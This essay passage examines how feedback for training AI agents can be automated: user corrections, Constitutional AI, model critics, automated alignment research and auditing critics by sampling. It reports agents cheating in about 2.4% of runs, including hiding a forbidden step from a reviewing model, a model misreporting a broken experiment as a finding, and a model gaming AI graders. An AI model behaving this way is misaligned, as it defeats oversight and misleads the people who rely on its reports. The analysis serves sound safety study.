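Most users give no usable correction, and those who do may differ from the rest. People who visit a website to compare chatbots, or who trade their logs for free access, are not a random sample of users. Praise can be especially misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers were praised were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users congratulate a model for breaking its safety rules. A system that reinforces every praised answer would therefore reinforce some answers that break those rules.

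Satisfying a user can also harm someone else. One of OpenClaw-RL's simulated users was a student who wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it. The agent learned to provide it, and the experiment counted this as a success, even though it could help a student mislead a teacher about who did the work.

Other users are mistaken or hostile. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell honest feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model. In their simulations, a model adopted a user's style within 50 exchanges and soon reversed what it had learned when the user's preferences changed. A hostile user could exploit that speed to teach the model bad behaviour, particularly if many people shared the model. Shi and colleagues added an instruction that new answers should be safe, and a filter removed some of the harmful conversations. Such measures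 can catch explicit content, but a politely worded false correction is much harder to detect.

Using the logs raises questions of consent and privacy. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations could leak private information, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and oversight. Someone who writes "no, my daughter is allergic to penicillin" is trying to get a safe answer, not to supply training data. Deleting the personal details may also delete what made the correction useful. WildChat's users knowingly exchanged their logs for access, which is clearer consent than a clause in the terms of service. But asking permission reduces the amount of data and may make the remaining users even less typical.

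### Tasks without free feedback

Error messages are most useful for programming and other computer work in which a tool responds to each step. User replies are better suited to everyday writing, editing and explanation, where people can tell when they didn't get what they wanted. A coding assistant can learn from both error messages when its code crashes in testing and replies from a user who notices that it worked on the wrong file.

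Neither source helps much with legal, medical and other specialist work in which users can't see the errors and no program can check for them. A client may thank a chatbot for a contract that lacks an important clause. Ordinary use is therefore unlikely to replace many of the expensive comments that such work needs. An unreleased product has no users to correct it, and rare tasks produce few corrections even after release. A robot that drops a cup also gets no error message explaining what was wrong with its grip.

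## What must people still supply when the feedback is automated?

Suppose a bank trains an agent to write letters to customers, and a language model comments on every draft. People no longer have to write the comments, but someone at the bank still has to tell the model what a good letter is and check whether its comments are right before the agent learns from them. Someone also has to decide cases the instructions don't cover, and answer to the customer who gets a wrong letter.

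### Written standards in place of labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) showed early on how far a written standard can replace human judgements. To train a chatbot not to help with harmful requests, Anthropic had previously paid people to label harmful answers. Its researchers replaced those labels with a short list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, the chatbot answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and is then trained to give the rewritten answer directly. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices replace people's preference comparisons.

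People still wrote the principles and supplied the comparisons that taught the chatbot to be helpful. But they no longer had to do more labelling for harm as the number of answers grew. If the developers changed their minds about what the chatbot should do, they could edit a principle and train again without collecting new labels from people. Outsiders can also read a list of principles far more easily than a large collection of individual judgements.

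A standard is only useful if the critic interprets it as its author intended. If the bank's instructions say that letters should be clear, the critic still has to decide whether a clear letter is a short one. Professionals don't always agree on such judgments either. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked finance professionals to choose the best of three answers to each of 101 questions about companies. Only 25 questions had an answer that won more than 60% of the votes. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different but reasonable ways of working, and someone has to choose between those because better wording of the standard can't settle it.

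### Critics that people check

Two OpenAI projects tested having a model write the criticism and a person check it. In the first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), paid labellers were shown a model's criticisms of the answers they were reviewing. With this help, they found more flaws in about the same time. The number of model criticisms they used was about the same as the number of flaws they had found without help, and they added some criticisms of their own. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

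The labellers edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they used. The rest may have needed no editing, or people may tend to accept a plausible criticism once they have read it. The count of flaws doesn't show which explanation is right.

The second project, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), trained a critic called CriticGPT to find mistakes in programs. On code in which language models had made real mistakes, evaluators preferred the model-written criticism to a person's in 63% of cases, and models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of that data did not involve code.

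The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A reviewer who believes a false report may break a working program. When contractors worked with a critic, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer false ones. The people therefore helped mainly by rejecting false comments. That is probably less work than writing comments from scratch, but it still takes someone who can tell a real bug from an imaginary one.

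Both critics learned from people. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on data from the same pool of labellers that it later assisted. Once trained on these human judgements, the critic could comment on any number of answers.

### What people supply when a test can decide

By 2026, agents could do much more of the work where a test existed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The study covered ten failures that others had already learned to measure, such as deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

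Each agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8. It reads earlier research, proposes a training method and gets about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to try it. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent uses the scores to plan its next attempt. On each benchmark, the score is

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%, so it gets 0.5. The program combines the benchmark scores with a geometric mean. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.5, but scores of 0.9 and 0 give √(0.9 × 0) = 0. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

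The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. But the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, so they didn't seem to need that guidance.

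An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, while one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200.

People supplied the test. They chose the failures and the benchmarks, and banned copying a stronger model or training on benchmark data. The project needed several different benchmarks for each failure, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. Somebody also had to check that each benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

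The agents sometimes broke the rules. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each method's code, much as CriticGPT reviewed programs, but here the method could run only if the model approved it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data to resemble the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewing model. The true number may be higher, since the 2.4% includes only detected cheating.

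### Trusted examples where no test exists

Nobody can test a research proposal before doing the research, so finding out whether a model can judge proposals requires examples that experts have already judged. These examples are hard to make. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

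Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the preferences of one pair of researchers with those of researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement was 53% before discussion and rose to 68% for preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence afterwards. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. When the team kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, 92 pairs remained, with estimated agreement of 77%.

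All this work produced fewer than a hundred trusted answers, and another expert would reject nearly a quarter of them. The answers also cover only cases where experts largely agreed, so a critic that did well on them might still give poor advice on proposals that divide experts, where a developer would most want help.

A cheaper approach is to reuse judgements that people made for another purpose. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. It has more than ten times as many examples as *TASTE* has pairs. However, the reviewers had read finished papers, so their scores may reflect both the idea and how well the authors carried it out.

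Claude Fable 5, the best model in Baig and colleagues' test, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. With a margin of error of about 10 points either way, that is hardly distinguishable from guessing and well short of 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of agents.

The test may underestimate what models can do. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

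### Models that judge their own work

Trusted examples written by people also protect against a critic's preference for its own style. Ling and colleagues list a bias towards their own output among the known faults of language models that act as judges. That bias matters most where people still do better work than models, as at the research group Epoch AI. The group tested six models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

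*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A critic that checked only whether the report matched the data would find nothing wrong, because the runs really had failed, so someone had to ask whether the experiment itself was broken.

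Work at this level can still be useful, but a person has to find and fix each mistake. When a model does meet the standard, people have far fewer mistakes to correct. Epoch dropped basic charts from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and it now partly automates making the charts.

Training against an automatic judge can make this problem worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement, but a developer who relied only on the grader could not detect such a mismatch.

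For open-ended work, people therefore still do much of the judging. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare every result with a paid professional's version. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and on 15.8% by mid-2026. The professional does each project only once, and that version can serve as the standard for every later model, but a person has to evaluate each new attempt.

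### Making a few minutes of expertise go further

Ling and colleagues at Microsoft tried to get marking criteria and good answers from professionals without asking them to write either. Three chatbots answer a question, such as what T-Mobile US's average profit margin has been over the past five years. The professionals see the answers side by side, pick the best one, and briefly write what they liked and what would improve it. A language model condenses their comments into themes and uses the themes to extend a rubric, or list of marking criteria. It keeps or strengthens each existing criterion and adds a new one only where the comments reveal a gap. It also rewrites the answers to follow the comments.

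On the T-Mobile question, all nine professionals chose the answer with a table. One wanted the latest figures first and a graph below the table, and another wanted data or a projection for 2025. Ten other professionals, who didn't know which version was which, later rated the rewritten answer 8.3 out of 10 on average and the original 5.7.

Over 21 days, 411 professionals wrote 3,853 comments on 520 questions. Each received $15 for ten questions, which comes to about $1.60 per comment before the recruitment platform's fees. That is close to the $1.52 calculated earlier for comments on Reddit summaries, even though these commenters were business professionals.

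Ling and colleagues say a comment takes less than five minutes to write, while they estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to write one answer. This comparison overstates the time saved, because each question received about seven comments. At two to three minutes per comment, professionals spent 15 to 22 minutes on each question. Writing an answer would still take 5 to 16 times as long.

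They tested the rewritten answers on the 50 questions where the first professionals had agreed most. A hundred others rated three versions of the winning answer:

| Version | Average rating out of 10 | Questions on which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 18 |
| Rewritten from comments | 7.33 | 22 |
| Rewritten from votes | 7.29 | 10 |

For the last version, the language model saw only which answer had won and had to infer why. This version did about as well on average as the one based on comments, so for this purpose the professionals might have saved time by only voting. It was also better at cutting irrelevant material, in one case shortening a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the version based on comments kept much of that material. But the comments led to changes that were more specific to finance and supplied the material for the rubric.

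Rewriting helped weak answers most, adding up to 4 points. Answers that started at 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Part of this drop is probably chance, because an answer that happened to get generous ratings is likely to score lower after any change. But Ling and colleagues also found that the model reorganised good answers unnecessarily and made them less specific. A system like this needs a rule for when to leave an answer alone, and people have to supply the judgements behind that rule.

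The method is better at capturing what professionals want from an answer than whether the answer is true. The participants regularly read or wrote business reports but weren't necessarily specialists in accounting or valuation. Nearly a third of their suggestions were blank or no longer than five words, and the most common requests in the first round were for better headings, summaries and tables. Seeing three answers side by side may also have drawn their attention to layout. A contract with a missing clause could pass through the whole process uncorrected. Ling and colleagues don't recommend the method for work that needs exact figures unless someone adds another check.

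### Auditing instead of writing every comment

A good reason to keep people involved in ordinary feedback, even when a model could write it, is that a person who comments on an agent's work also sees the work and may notice that something has gone wrong. If a model critic takes over, its mistakes can enter training without anyone seeing them. They are also likely to repeat. In the earlier cast-iron pan example, one person who doesn't know that the pan rusts would misinform one robot, but a critic with the same gap could misinform every robot it trains.

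Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* raises the possibility that models will produce millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. People could then find it very difficult to tell whether the models were acting as intended.

One can reply that human feedback was never a very reliable check. McAleese and colleagues' critic models found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless. Someone who writes hundreds of routine comments may also pay less attention to each than someone who checks a small sample. Instead of writing every comment, people could set the standard, test the critic on trusted examples and audit some of its comments.

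Sampling works well for common mistakes. If a critic is wrong in 2% of its comments, the chance that a random sample of n comments contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which passes 95% when n reaches 149. At three minutes each, checking 149 comments takes about seven and a half hours. The required sample is practically the same whether the critic has written ten thousand comments or ten million, so auditing doesn't have the main disadvantage of human feedback, that the work grows with the agent's experience.

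Sampling works badly for rare mistakes. If one comment in 10,000 is wrong, the auditors need about 30,000 comments for the same 95% chance, which takes roughly 1,500 hours. Auditors who miss half of the mistakes in the 2% case need about 300 comments instead of 149, and no sample is large enough to reveal a kind of mistake they can't recognise. In law or medicine the auditors must therefore be specialists, though the developer needs far fewer hours from them than if they wrote every comment.

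The case for auditing seems stronger for ordinary feedback, where mistakes are frequent enough to find and easy enough to correct, than for cases where one rare mistake could do great harm. In those cases, people may have to check every result before anyone acts on it, however good the critic's record is.

An audit also has no effect unless someone has the authority to stop the training when the audit finds too many mistakes. The acceptable number depends on the use, and a sample can't determine it. A 2% error rate might be acceptable in comments on cake recipes but not in comments on doses of penicillin. The developer who chose the critic and decided to release the agent has to set the limit. If it was too generous, the developer also has to answer for the harm in ways the critic can't, such as compensating a patient or correcting the bank's letter to a customer.
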